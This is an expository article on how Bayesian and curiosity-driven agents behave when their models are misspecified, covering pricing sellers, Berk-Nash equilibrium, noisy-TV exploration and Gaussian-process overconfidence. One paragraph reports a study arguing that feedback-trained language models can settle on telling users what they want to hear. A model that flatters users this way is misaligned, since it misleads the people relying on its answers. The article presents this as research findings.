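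These results make a bad prior a doubtful explanation for much of this behaviour. A Bayesian agent with a bad prior stops because its beliefs imply that more information isn't worth gathering, and different evidence would make it stop at a different time. In many of these models, stopping seems unrelated to the model's beliefs. *DoGBench* cites a related finding from *CaRT* (2025), a project that trains language models to decide when they have enough information. *CaRT* found that models may rely on superficial cues, such as the number of turns so far, instead of checking whether they have the decisive fact. A better prior would not help such a model decide when to stop, because it doesn't use a prior for that decision.

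## What happens when the truth is not among the hypotheses?

If the model is misspecified, data can only move the agent from one wrong hypothesis to another. The agent's beliefs determine its actions, its actions determine which data it sees, and those data shift its beliefs towards whichever hypothesis predicts them best. This loop can keep the agent taking a bad action forever, or switching endlessly between two actions.

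### A seller with two wrong demand curves

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) works out what can happen in the simplest case, where an agent uses Thompson sampling with two hypotheses and two actions. The paper applies the result to a seller learning how sales depend on price.

Suppose the seller thinks that average sales at price $p$ are either $12-p$ ("high demand") or $8-p$ ("low demand"), with noise of variance 1 in both cases. Revenue is price times sales, so the best price is 6 under high demand and 4 under low demand. In each round the seller draws one of the two curves from its posterior and charges that curve's best price. On both curves, raising the price by 1 lowers average sales by 1. In the true market, it lowers them by a different amount, so neither curve is right.

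Let $\pi$ be the seller's belief in high demand. It is easiest to follow the log-odds, $S=\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$, because Bayes' rule then works by addition. Each round adds the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods of the observed sales. The average amount added at a given price is the drift at that price:

$$\Delta_p=\mathrm{KL}(g_p\,\|\,f^{\text{low}}_p)-\mathrm{KL}(g_p\,\|\,f^{\text{high}}_p)$$

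Here $g_p$ is the true distribution of sales at price $p$, and the two $f_p$ are the distributions the hypotheses predict. The drift is positive when high demand fits the sales at that price better and negative when low demand does. The rate at which evidence built up for the 75% hypothesis about the risky arm was a drift of this kind.

For normal distributions with variance 1, the KL divergence is half the squared difference between the averages. The seller's two predictions are always 4 apart, with a midpoint of $10-p$, so the drift simplifies to

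$$\Delta_p=4\times\big(\text{true average sales at } p-(10-p)\big)$$

The seller charges 6 with probability $\pi$ and 4 otherwise, so its log-odds change by $\pi\Delta_6+(1-\pi)\Delta_4$ per round on average. The long-run outcome depends mainly on the signs of the two drifts. The table gives one market for each of the three cases.

| True demand | Drift at 6 | Drift at 4 | Case | Long-run price | Revenue per round | Revenue at the better price |
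|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7.5-0.5p$ | +2 | −2 | Self-confirming | 6 for ever or 4 for ever | 27 or 22 | 27 |
| $17-2p$ | +4 | +12 | Uniform dominance | 6 for ever | 30 | 36 |
| $12.5-1.5p$ | −2 | +2 | Self-defeating | Each half the time | 23.5 on average | 26 |

### Locking in

In the first market, buyers are less sensitive to price than the seller thinks. At a price of 6, average sales are 4.5, which is closer to the high-demand curve's prediction of 6 than to the low-demand curve's prediction of 2. At a price of 4, average sales are 5.5, which is closer to the low-demand prediction of 4 than to the high-demand prediction of 8. The data at each price therefore support the curve under which that price is best.

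Dai and colleagues prove that the belief in high demand then goes to either 0 or 1. Suppose early sales happen to favour low demand. The seller sets the price at 4 more often, and each round at that price typically multiplies the odds of low demand by about seven. The chance of trying the higher price shrinks just as fast, so the seller tries it only a limited number of times, even if the game never ends. It earns 22 a round instead of 27 while growing more certain that demand is low.

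The price the seller settles on depends on the prior and on luck in the early rounds. In this market the two hypotheses are mirror images, so a seller who starts at 50% has an even chance of settling on either price. Premature satiation occurs here even though the prior is not bad, as it was in the previous section, but as fair as these two curves allow.

Uniform dominance means that one hypothesis fits better whatever the agent does, so the agent comes to believe it unless it starts out certain of another. Long-run regret is then zero only if the winning hypothesis recommends the better action. Dai and colleagues' summary of the two-action case lists the regret as zero without this condition, but their formula for larger classes makes the condition clear. In the second market, average sales are 5 at a price of 6 and 9 at a price of 4. The high-demand curve is closer at both prices, predicting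 sales of 6 and 8, so the seller settles on a price of 6. It earns 6 less per round than it would at a price of 4, because the curve greatly underestimates how many more buyers the lower price would bring in.

No loop occurs if both hypotheses recommend the same action. The agent then takes that action in every round, whatever its posterior. If the other action is better, the agent incurs the full regret every time.

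### Never settling

In the third market, buyers are more sensitive to price than the seller thinks. At a price of 6, average sales are 3.5, closer to the 2 expected if demand is low than to the 6 expected if it is high. So the seller comes to believe demand is low and cuts the price to 4. Average sales at that price are 6.5, closer to the 8 expected if demand is high than to the 4 expected if it is low, so the seller raises the price again.

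Dai and colleagues prove that the seller's belief never settles in this case. In the long run, it follows a fixed probability distribution over all values between 0 and 1, whatever the prior was. The belief swings widely because the noise in a single round's sales typically changes the odds by a factor of about 50. The seller is often more than 90% sure of one curve and, a few rounds later, more than 90% sure of the other, so the price keeps changing even though the market stays the same.

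The long-run share of each price follows from the drifts. If the log-odds are to wander without running off in either direction, their average change must be zero, so the share of rounds at price 6 is

$$\alpha=\frac{\Delta_4}{\Delta_4-\Delta_6}=\frac{2}{2+2}=\frac12$$

The seller earns 21 a round at a price of 6 and 26 at a price of 4, so on average it earns 2.5 less a round than it would by always charging 4. This is how satiation fails in a Thompson sampler. The next section covers agents that explicitly calculate the value of information.

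Dai and colleagues also simulated each case, with 300 runs of 500 rounds. In most of these simulations, one hypothesis predicted an average reward of 1 from the first arm and −1 from the second, and the other hypothesis predicted the reverse. When the arms' true average rewards were 0.6 and 0.2, the agent locked in to one of them. Both averages were above 0, the midpoint of the predictions, so whichever arm the agent tried looked like the better one. When the averages were −0.2 and −0.6, both were below the midpoint, so whichever arm it tried made the other look better, and it kept switching.

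A seller who overestimates price sensitivity can lock in to either of two prices by chance but cannot switch for ever. The reverse is true for a seller who underestimates it. Both outcomes also require true demand to fall within a certain range, because outside it one curve fits better at both prices. If raising the price by 1 really loses 1.5 sales, for example, endless switching requires true demand of $\omega-1.5p$ with $\omega$ between 12 and 13. The range widens as the error in the slope grows, and it runs from 14 to 16 if raising the price by 1 loses two sales.

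The market and the hypotheses determine the signs of the drifts, so changing how the agent chooses between actions doesn't change those signs. A greedy seller, who charges whichever of the two prices has the higher expected revenue, switches prices when its belief crosses 50%, so it too would lock in to one price in the first market and keep switching in the third. Random exploration wouldn't end the lock-in at 4 either. If the seller picked a price at random in a tenth of the rounds, the average evidence for low demand would fall only from 2 to 1.8 a round. Making each observation count for less, a remedy examined later, shrinks both drifts but doesn't change their signs.

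### Berk-Nash equilibrium

Economists had known for decades that a wrong model could keep an agent switching between actions. Nyarko's *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (1991) showed that a monopolist with a wrong model of demand can keep changing its price forever, because the hypothesis that best fits the data from each price makes another price look better.

Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, supplied a general definition of the places where such an agent can come to rest. Let $\sigma(a)$ be the share of the time that the agent takes action $a$. The fit of a hypothesis $\theta$ is its KL divergence from the truth, weighted by how often the agent takes each action:

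$$K(\sigma,\theta)=\sum_a \sigma(a)\,\mathrm{KL}(g_a\,\|\,f_{\theta,a})$$

The shares $\sigma$ are a Berk-Nash equilibrium if some belief gives positive probability only to hypotheses with the smallest $K(\sigma,\theta)$ and makes every action the agent takes optimal. A Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, would require correct beliefs instead of best-fitting ones. Actions the agent never takes have zero weight in $K$, so a hypothesis can be badly wrong about them without fitting any worse.

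Esponda and Pouzo proved that if the agent's behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. In the first market, one such equilibrium is to charge 4 for ever while believing demand is low, and another is to charge 6 for ever while believing demand is high. The theorem does not guarantee that behaviour will converge, or that each equilibrium is reachable from some reasonable prior.

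Their pricing example generalises Nyarko's. A seller can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at a price of 2 and 2 at a price of 10, so average revenue is 68 at the low price and 20 at the high price. The seller believes that demand is a straight line, $a-bp$, with $a$ between 33 and 40 and $b$ between 3 and 3.5. The line through the true points is $42-4p$, which lies outside these limits. If the seller keeps charging 2, the best fit is $40-3p$, which predicts sales of 10 and revenue of 100 at the high price, so the seller switches to 10. If the seller keeps charging 10, every best-fitting line predicts revenue of more than 50 at the low price, so the seller switches back.

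In the only equilibrium, the agent charges the low price 35/36 of the time and the high price 1/36 of the time. The agent believes that demand is $40-\frac{10}{3}p$, so both prices seem to earn about 66.7. This mixture loses about 1.3 a round compared with always charging the low price of 2. An agent that never settles can therefore lose little when taking the bad action gives such clear evidence against it that the agent seldom takes it.

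This framework partly describes the self-defeating case, though Dai and colleagues place that case outside it because the seller's belief never settles. In the third market, charging each price half the time is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, supported by a belief of 50%. The two curves fit equally well when each price is charged half the time, and the two prices have the same expected revenue when the belief is 50%. The theory correctly predicts how often the seller charges each price, but the seller's actual belief is seldom near 50%.

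Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, studied these long-run shares directly. In their first example, an event happens with probability 3/4 after one action and 1/4 after the other, but the agent believes that its actions have no effect on the event. The first action gives a reward if the event does not happen, and the second gives a reward if it does. The results of each action make the other look better, so the agent never settles on one, but the share of each action converges to one half. Both actions give a reward a quarter of the time, so switching between them does not lower the agent's average reward.

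In another of their examples, even the share of rounds spent on each action keeps changing. When most of the agent's experience comes from one of the three actions, the next one looks best, and the third leads back to the first. Each new round changes the overall shares less as the record grows, so each cycle takes longer than the last. An observer who saw only part of one cycle could easily conclude that the agent had settled.

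### Which wrong models last?

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) proved that a misspecified agent's beliefs and actions converge in a class of problems where the unknown quantity and the available actions both vary continuously and a single number summarises the agent's beliefs. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) showed that a misspecified agent's actions can converge only to a stricter kind of Berk-Nash equilibrium.

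Often many hypotheses fit the data equally well, and Berk's theorem does not settle which of them the agent will believe. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, answers this for hypotheses that form a continuum. Belief concentrates on the explanations that require the fewest quantities to take exact values, after allowing for how exact each value has to be. In Jin's example, a worker with a stalled career can conclude either that they have no ability, so their circumstances make no difference, or that they have some ability and their circumstances cancel it out exactly. The first explanation requires only one quantity to take an exact value, while the second requires two, so more of the hypotheses near the first fit almost as well. Bayesian updating therefore leads the worker to the first explanation, even though the data do not favour it and the prior has no preference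 for simplicity.

Jin also found that an agent's actions can cycle even when the truth is among its hypotheses. But the worlds where this happens have a total prior probability of zero, so the finding hardly weakens the link between endless switching and misspecification.

A wrong model might also disappear because the people who use it do badly. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (He and Libgober, 2025) studies this possibility where people's payoffs depend on one another's behaviour, comparing the true payoffs of agents who use different models. Such competition selects for good actions, which need not come from true beliefs. In the first market, a seller locked in at a price of 4 would lose out to one who understood demand. But if 4 and 6 were the only prices, a seller locked in at 6 would earn as much as the informed seller, and its wrong model would survive.

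In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to language models. They treat a model trained on human feedback as an agent that cannot tell approval from accuracy. Depending on the rewards, such an agent can settle on telling users what they want to hear, or alternate between doing that and being accurate. They report the predicted patterns in tests on six families of models, and argue that designers should work on what a model can believe as well as on its rewards. The tests show behaviour that fits the theory, but they are weaker evidence that this behaviour comes from beliefs the models update from data. The experiments on when language models stop searching give some reason to doubt that it does.

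### Adding more hypotheses

The seller's trouble comes partly from having so few curves to choose from. Suppose it also considers $10-p$, under which the best price is 5. In both the first and the third market, this curve is within 0.5 of the true average sales at prices of 4, 5 and 6, while the other two are always off by at least 1.5. The new curve uniformly dominates the others, so the seller settles on a price of 5 and earns 25 a round. That is more than the 22 earned by a seller locked in at 4 or the average of 23.5 from endless switching. But the new curve is also false, and the best price in either market would earn more than 25.

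An extra hypothesis can also make no difference. If the seller in the third market adds $16-p$ instead, the new curve fits worse than $12-p$ at every price the seller might charge. Its posterior probability soon becomes negligible, and the seller keeps switching between prices of 4 and 6.

Dai and colleagues extend their analysis to any finite number of hypotheses. The action taken under each hypothesis now shifts the log-odds of all the hypotheses at once, so its drift is a list of numbers, one for each hypothesis compared with a fixed reference hypothesis. On average, belief moves by the mean of these lists, weighted by the current probabilities. The agent can keep switching among all its hypotheses only if the drifts cancel under some set of positive weights. Otherwise, belief moves towards a state in which at least one hypothesis has a probability of zero.

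A balance point does not guarantee endless switching, because it can be unstable. The pushes cancel at a belief of 50% in both the first and third markets, but departures from 50% tend to grow in the first and shrink in the third. Dai and colleagues give conditions under which a balance point with many hypotheses pulls belief back strongly enough for switching to continue for ever. When hypotheses drop out, the same analysis applies to those that remain, so an agent might discard most of a large class and then switch for ever among the last few.

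They also estimate how rare a balance point is. If the numbers in the drift lists are independent random draws, equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that a balance point exists among $M$ hypotheses is $2^{1-M}$, which is one half for two hypotheses and 1 in 512 for ten. Switching among all the hypotheses in a large class should therefore be rare, and settling on one or a few should be the usual outcome.

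The independence assumption is strong, because real hypotheses tend to share errors, as the seller's curves share a wrong slope, and their drifts are then related. The estimate also does not measure how good the surviving hypotheses are. Dai and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions about the misspecification, average regret is not guaranteed to fall in the long run.

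## Why can a wrong model keep information looking valuable for ever?

The entropy of the prior limits only how much a Bayesian agent expects to learn, averaged over the worlds in its hypothesis class. If the real world is outside that class, the agent's belief can swing between hypotheses any number of times, and each swing adds to the information it gains.

Suppose an agent gives each of two hypotheses 50%, so its prior has an entropy of 1 bit. If evidence raises its belief in one of them to 99%, the information gain is 0.92 bits. If later evidence brings the belief back to 50%, the agent gains another 2.33 bits, because KL divergence is positive for any change of belief, including a loss of confidence. The two gains total 3.25 bits, which is more than the prior's entropy, and the same cycle can happen again.

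The agent does not expect its belief to keep reversing. Its current belief equals the average of its possible later beliefs, so when it is 99% sure of a hypothesis, it sees at most a 2% chance of ever falling back to 50%. It puts the chance of ten such reversals at no more than about one in 10¹⁷. But they can be routine if the true world is not among those the agent considers possible.

Cohen and colleagues show that the expected information gain from a course of action equals the average KL divergence between each hypothesis's predictions and the agent's overall prediction, weighted by belief. It therefore measures how much the hypotheses disagree about what the agent will see, and the formula does not depend on what the true world is. Their proof that exploration dies away requires one of the hypotheses to be true. In that case, the true hypothesis's posterior probability almost surely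 stays above some positive level, and the disagreement fades. If none is true, the hypotheses can go on disagreeing, and whenever the agent's belief is split between them again, it expects to learn a lot by finding out which one is right.

### The seller who never stops experimenting

Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017), in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, proved that a wrong model can keep information looking valuable for ever, even to an agent that plans perfectly. The Thompson sampler in the previous section also switched prices for ever, but it never calculated the value of information. Their seller does calculate it, and deliberately gives up profit to learn.

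The seller can charge a low, middle or high price, which the paper scales to −1, 0 and 1. The seller considers two profit functions, $2a-a^2$ and $-2a-a^2$, where $a$ is the price. The high price is best under the first and the low price is best under the second. The true profit is $-a^2-0.3$, so the middle price is best.

| Price | Profit if the high price is best | Profit if the low price is best | True average profit |
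|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |

Profits arrive continuously, with random noise whose size $\sigma$ the seller knows. At the high price, the true average profit of −1.3 is 2.3 away from what the "high" model predicts but only 1.7 away from what the "low" model predicts. Charging the high price therefore produces evidence for the "low" model, and by symmetry charging the low price produces evidence for the "high" model. The log-odds of the "high" model drift on average at rate $-1.2a/\sigma^2$, so a seller who is confident in either model gradually becomes less sure of it.

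At the middle price, the two models predict the same profit, so the seller's belief does not change. Actual profits there are 0.3 lower than predicted, but this counts equally against both models.

The outcome depends on whether the seller ever charges the middle price. At a belief of 50%, it expects a profit of −1 from either extreme price and 0 from the middle one. A seller who cares only about present profit charges the middle price whenever its belief is between 25% and 75%. It then gets no more evidence about which model is right, so it keeps charging that price.

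A seller who also cares about the future weighs that loss against what it expects to learn. Let $p$ be its belief in the "high" model and $v(p)$ the best discounted average profit it expects. Fudenberg and colleagues show that, wherever experimenting is worth more than the middle price,

$$v(p)=\max_a\left[\pi_p(a)+\frac{\big(I(a)\,p(1-p)\big)^2}{2r}\,v''(p)\right]$$

The term $\pi_p(a)$ is the profit the seller expects now, and the rest is the value of learning. $I(a)$ is the gap between the two models' predictions divided by the noise. Here $I(a) = 4a/\sigma$, so the seller learns nothing at the middle price, $a = 0$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at 50%, where evidence moves belief most. The curvature $v''(p)$ measures how much the seller gains when its belief spreads out towards 0 or 1. Profit at a time $t$ from now counts for $e^{-rt}$ as much as profit today, where $r$ is the seller's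 discount rate.

For a seller who uses only the two extreme prices, the solution at a belief of 50% is

$$v(\tfrac12)=-1+\frac{2}{\sqrt{1+r\sigma^2/2}}$$

The −1 is the immediate loss and the fraction is the value of learning. The seller compares their sum with 0, the value of charging the middle price for ever. Experimenting is better when the discount rate $r$ is below $6/\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ is 1, a seller with a discount rate of 1 expects to average 0.63 by experimenting. With a discount rate of 16 it would expect −0.33, so it charges the middle price.

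Above the threshold, the seller settles on the middle price with probability 1. Fudenberg and colleagues give the seller's final belief as 50%, but their argument implies that the belief stops changing at whatever value it has when it enters the range where the middle price looks best.

Below the threshold, the seller never charges the middle price, and neither its price nor its belief ever settles. About half the time, it is more than 99% sure of one of the two wrong models. About 15% of the time, its belief is between 25% and 75%, so it knowingly charges a price with a lower expected profit to learn. The drift and the noise together determine these shares, which stay the same however long the seller has been in business.

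The patient seller averages −1.3, while the impatient one ends up with −0.3. Patience had the opposite effect in the two-arm example, where a longer game made an agent with a bad prior more willing to try the risky arm. Fudenberg and colleagues confirm that patience helps when one of the two models is true. If each model's best action is informative, a sufficiently patient agent ends up taking the truly best action. With a wrong model, patience can instead make the agent pass up the one action it would have settled on. They prove that if belief converges at one discount rate, it converges at every higher one, so making the agent more impatient never starts the cycling.

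More precise data can do the same harm as patience. Halving the noise in the sales figures quadruples the threshold, so a seller who was content with the middle price may start experimenting and never stop.

The threshold does not depend on the 0.3 in the true profit function, because the seller calculates it using only its own two models. The seller would experiment just as willingly if true profit were $-a^2-0.03$. The smaller shortfall would only make its doubts return more slowly, so it would be more than 99% sure of a wrong model about 93% of the time. If true profit were slightly above $-a^2$, profits at each extreme price would support the model under which that price is best, and a patient seller would end up charging one of those prices for ever.

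### When belief does settle

Fudenberg and colleagues give a condition that rules out endless experimentation at any discount rate. They call a model $\theta$ a uniform best explanation if, for every action $a$,

$$\big|\pi^\theta(a)-\tilde\pi(a)\big|\le\tfrac12\big|\pi^1(a)-\pi^0(a)\big|$$

$\tilde\pi$ is the true payoff function, and $\pi^1$ and $\pi^0$ are the two that the agent considers. One of these two models must match the true payoff to within half the gap between them, and it must be the same model for every action. In the seller's case, half the gap at either extreme price is 2. The "low" model passes at the high price, with an error of 1.7, but fails at the low price, with an error of 2.3. The "high" model passes at the low price but fails at the high one, so neither passes at both.

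The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Their full result is that belief keeps moving for ever only if each model's best action generates no net evidence in that model's favour and the agent never reaches a belief at which it prefers an uninformative action. If the seller had no middle price, it would cycle however impatient it was.

A seller that settles on one price may not settle on the best one. Suppose true profit were $0.4a-a^2-0.3$. The "high" model would then fit better at both extreme prices, and a patient seller would end up charging the high price for ever. It would earn −0.9, which is better than the −1.3 from cycling but worse than the −0.3 available at the middle price.

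A choice between a safe arm and a risky arm cannot produce endless cycling, because a sufficiently pessimistic agent always prefers the safe arm, where it learns nothing more. Fudenberg and colleagues show that if the risky arm's true payoff is closer to the agent's low estimate than to its high one, the agent eventually stops pulling it. If the payoff is closer to the high estimate, the agent may pull it for ever, which can still be a mistake. If the safe arm gave 0.7, an agent that considered only 75% and 25% possible could pull a 60% arm indefinitely because it was wrongly confident in the 75% estimate, not because it wanted to learn more.

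One objection is that the seller would notice its price going up and down and reconsider its model. Fudenberg and colleagues offer two replies. With random noise, any record of profits is possible under the seller's models, so cycling can't rule them out, and a Bayesian need not reject a model just because something unlikely has happened. They also suggest that the analysis could describe what an agent does before it tests and rejects its model, which is a step outside Bayesian updating.

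The first reply is enough for an agent that only applies Bayes' rule, because the rule only compares the models with each other, even if ten reversals are nearly impossible under both. For a person or a company, the second reply is more believable, and the information then keeps looking valuable only until someone checks the model. The seller can check easily, because whenever it is nearly certain, it expects a profit close to 1 but gets −1.3 on average.

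The analysis covers only two hypotheses, and Fudenberg and colleagues say that three or more would need new mathematics. A third model with profit $-a^2$ would fit better than the other two at both extreme prices and would lead the seller to the middle price.

### Mistaking noise for something to learn

The seller knew exactly how noisy its profits were. An agent that misjudges noise can keep exploring for a different reason. It mistakes randomness for a pattern it hasn't worked out yet.

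The simplest case is an agent that looks for surprises. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, compare an entropy-seeking agent, which prefers observations that it finds hard to predict, with an agent that maximises expected information gain. The two goals differ by one term:

$$H(O)=I(\Theta;O)+H(O\mid\Theta)$$

$H(O)$ is the entropy of the next observation, $I(\Theta;O)$ is the expected information gain, and $H(O\mid\Theta)$ is the noise, the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. The entropy of the prior limits the total information gain but not the noise. For the agent with a 20% belief in the risky arm, the entropy of the next payout is 0.93 bits, of which 0.12 bits are expected information and 0.81 bits are noise. After a million pulls the expected information is almost zero, but an entropy-seeking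 agent still values the next pull at about 0.81 bits.

In a deterministic world, the noise term is zero, and both the entropy-seeking agent and the agent that maximises information gain eventually learn to act optimally. In a random world, noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent. Aslanides simulated this in a small grid. Two versions of the entropy-seeking agent got stuck on a source of noise and stopped exploring, while the agent that maximised information gain explored normally.

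Counting only information gain keeps an agent from valuing noise if its hypotheses describe the noise correctly, but if they don't, the agent can still mistake noise for information. For example, if the risky arm pays out half the time, an agent that considers only payout rates of 75% and 25% never settles on either. Each time it returns to thinking the two wrong rates equally likely, it expects the next pull to give it 0.19 bits of information about which one is correct.

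### Curiosity bonuses in neural networks

Agents built from neural networks rarely keep a full posterior over possible worlds. Designers who want them to explore usually add a curiosity bonus to the reward. In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed using the agent's prediction error as the bonus, which sends the agent to places it doesn't yet understand, but also to places nobody could predict. In the noisy-TV problem, for example, an agent watching a television that shows static can never predict the next picture, so it keeps receiving the bonus forever.

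Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, tested an agent on a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half always shows the same picture, while every visit to a cell in the other half produces a new random one. The agent starts on the random side, next to the boundary. After 35,000 steps, they measured how badly the agent's model predicted the fixed pictures, averaging over five runs.

| Bonus | Final prediction error |
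|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Unfamiliarity of the picture | 6.84 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Fall in prediction error after one update | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Unfamiliarity of the position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus a learned noise level | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

The "unfamiliarity" bonus comes from random network distillation, which trains one network to copy the outputs of a second, fixed network and uses the remaining error as the bonus. This bonus stays high for the random pictures. The agent that pursued raw prediction error stopped visiting the learnable half within the first few thousand steps. Four of the bonuses did worse than no bonus, though random movement is unusually effective in an open grid.

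Bhaskara and Wang's own method trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much error will remain once the model finishes learning, and subtracts that estimate from the current error to get the bonus. If the critic underestimates the noise somewhere, the bonus there is too high and the agent keeps returning. Each return gives the critic another example, which raises its estimate until the bonus disappears. In the experiment, the critic came within 5% of the true noise level after about 400 steps. The seller and the gambler have no equivalent correction, because their hypotheses are fixed. Bhaskara and Wang have tested the method only in this grid.

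A related approach gives the agent a bonus for improving its predictions. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) sets this bonus to the difference between the error expected before the latest update and the error after it. The paper proves that if the noise is simple and constant, the bonus is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. In a test with images of digits, one image always led to itself and another led to a random digit. The bonus faded for both after about 150 steps. An older method that estimates noise and subtracts it took about 400 steps, and for a while it gave the random image the larger bonus.

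Another experiment used a simulated car on a hill, with and without an action that replaces what the agent sees with random numbers. The agent rewarded for improvement covered 77% of the possible positions and speeds without the noise and 67% with it. A method that measures disagreement among several models fell from 91% to 61%, and another curiosity method fell from 91% to 13%. The result supports the claim that rewarding improvement makes an agent less vulnerable to noise, but four of the six rival methods covered more ground when there was no noise. With noise, the new method's six-point lead over the disagreement method was also smaller than the variation among its own runs.

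### How well can current methods tell noise from ignorance?

Many of these methods need to separate epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove, from aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain. Mucsányi and colleagues found in 2024 that estimates of the two were almost interchangeable. Across many methods, their rank correlations were 0.8 to 0.999, where 1 means that both estimates rank every case in the same order, according to *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), the correlation reached 0.91 for one Bayesian network. An explorer that relied on such estimates would be drawn to noisy places almost as strongly as to unknown ones.

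Real noise and real ignorance often go together, because we learn less from each observation where data are noisy. A high correlation between a method's estimates of the two therefore doesn't prove that the method has failed. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, allowed for this by taking the inputs from 13 real datasets and generating the outcomes themselves, so that they knew the correct answers. True noise and the true spread of plausible explanations had an average correlation of 0.42. All but one of the methods they compared overstated this correlation by 0.15 or less, a milder problem than earlier work suggested.

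Across 17 methods, the correlation between estimated and true values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for noise, but only from 0.16 to 0.69 for ignorance. The measure of ignorance here includes the model's own errors, and every method tracked the spread of plausible explanations better than it tracked this fuller measure. A misspecified model can have a narrow posterior and still be far from the truth.

Better training may help. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) describes networks that learn the two estimates through separate parameters, using prediction errors for one and persistent ambiguity in the labels for the other. The separation substantially reduced the correlation on five benchmarks without making predictions worse. But the training needs examples of real ambiguity, such as cases where human annotators disagree,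 which an agent exploring somewhere new will rarely have.

The opposite confusion, mistaking ignorance for noise, makes an agent stop too early. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025), a separate paper with the same short title, shows that a method that ignores its model's bias overestimates noise and underestimates ignorance. An agent using those estimates would attribute its model's errors to chance.

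The critic in Bhaskara and Wang's method can have the same effect. It subtracts the error that will remain after training, including error from real patterns that the network is too small to represent. Bhaskara and Wang consider this an efficient use of limited capacity, and it is if nobody can enlarge the network. But if someone could, the agent now has no incentive to explore the places where its data would have shown that the network was too small.

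## What goes wrong in optimisers and experiment planners that rely on these calculations?

Engineers and scientists use these calculations in working software. A Bayesian optimiser searches for the best settings, such as a robot's gait or a neural network's learning rate, when each test takes a lot of time or money. An experiment planner chooses the measurements that should reveal the most about an unknown quantity. Both use far more hypotheses than a seller who considers only two demand curves, but they can still stop searching a region too early or collect misleading data.

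### How a Bayesian optimiser chooses its next test

Let $f(x)$ be the performance at setting $x$. The optimiser can measure it at one setting at a time, usually with some noise, and it needs a prior over the whole function to judge what the settings it hasn't tried might give. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of settings follow a joint normal distribution. The user supplies an average, usually zero, and a kernel, which states how strongly the values at two settings are correlated. A common kernel is

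$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The number $\ell$ is the length scale. The function has almost the same value at settings much closer together than $\ell$, and nearly independent values at settings much further apart, so a long length scale describes a slowly changing function. The user also supplies a noise level $\sigma^2$, the variance of repeated measurements at one setting.

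After some measurements with results $y$, Bayes' rule gives a normal distribution for $f(x)$ at every setting, with mean and variance

$$\mu(x)=\mathbf k^\top(\mathbf K+\sigma^2\mathbf I)^{-1}y,\qquad s^2(x)=1-\mathbf k^\top(\mathbf K+\sigma^2\mathbf I)^{-1}\mathbf k$$

Here $\mathbf k$ lists the correlations between $x$ and the measured settings, and $\mathbf K$ lists those among the measured settings. A 95% confidence band extends about two standard deviations on either side of the mean.

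The optimiser then needs a rule for choosing the next setting. Wang and de Freitas (2014), in *Theoretical Analysis of Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Gaussian Process Hyper-Parameters*, describe expected improvement as the default in popular software. If $f^+$ is the best value so far,

$$\mathrm{EI}(x)=\mathbb E\big[\max\{0,f(x)-f^+\}\big]=s(x)\,\big[a\,\Phi(a)+\varphi(a)\big],\qquad a=\frac{\mu(x)-f^+}{s(x)}$$

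where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is a one-step value of information. If there is no noise and the user will adopt the best setting measured, it is exactly the amount by which the next measurement should improve the final choice. Dearden and colleagues' gain has the same form for an action that is not the current favourite.

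Expected improvement is high where the mean is high or the band is wide. A popular alternative, GP-UCB, measures wherever the upper edge of the band is highest. Where the band is too narrow, an optimiser using either rule explores too little.

### When the length scale is too long

Suppose an optimiser has made noise-free measurements at two settings that are 2 apart, and both gave a value of 0. Its best result so far is 1, from a setting too far away to affect the calculation. It must decide whether to measure halfway between the two settings that gave 0.

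| Assumed length scale | Standard deviation at the midpoint | Chance that the midpoint beats 1 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 4.6% | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.08 | about 10⁻³⁷ | about 10⁻³⁹ |

If a measurement costs 0.005, the first optimiser makes it and the second does not. Suppose the true length scale is 1. A value of 0.6 at the midpoint would then be about one standard deviation from the mean, but under the second optimiser's model it would be more than seven standard deviations away. The second optimiser's band would exclude that value, and the optimiser would not take the measurement that could reveal the error.

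Measurements elsewhere don't widen the band either. The formula for $s^2(x)$ does not contain the results $y$. For a given length scale and noise level, the band narrows as measurements accumulate, however badly they fit the model.

Neiswanger and Ramdas (2020), in *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes*, demonstrated this with the same two length scales. They drew a function from a Gaussian process with a length scale of 1, gave the model a length scale of 3, and measured the function at random settings between −10 and 10. After three measurements the model's 95% band was already narrow and wrong, and dozens more measurements did not correct it. Since the settings were random, biased sampling cannot explain the error. The experiment does not show that this overconfidence makes an explorer stop early.

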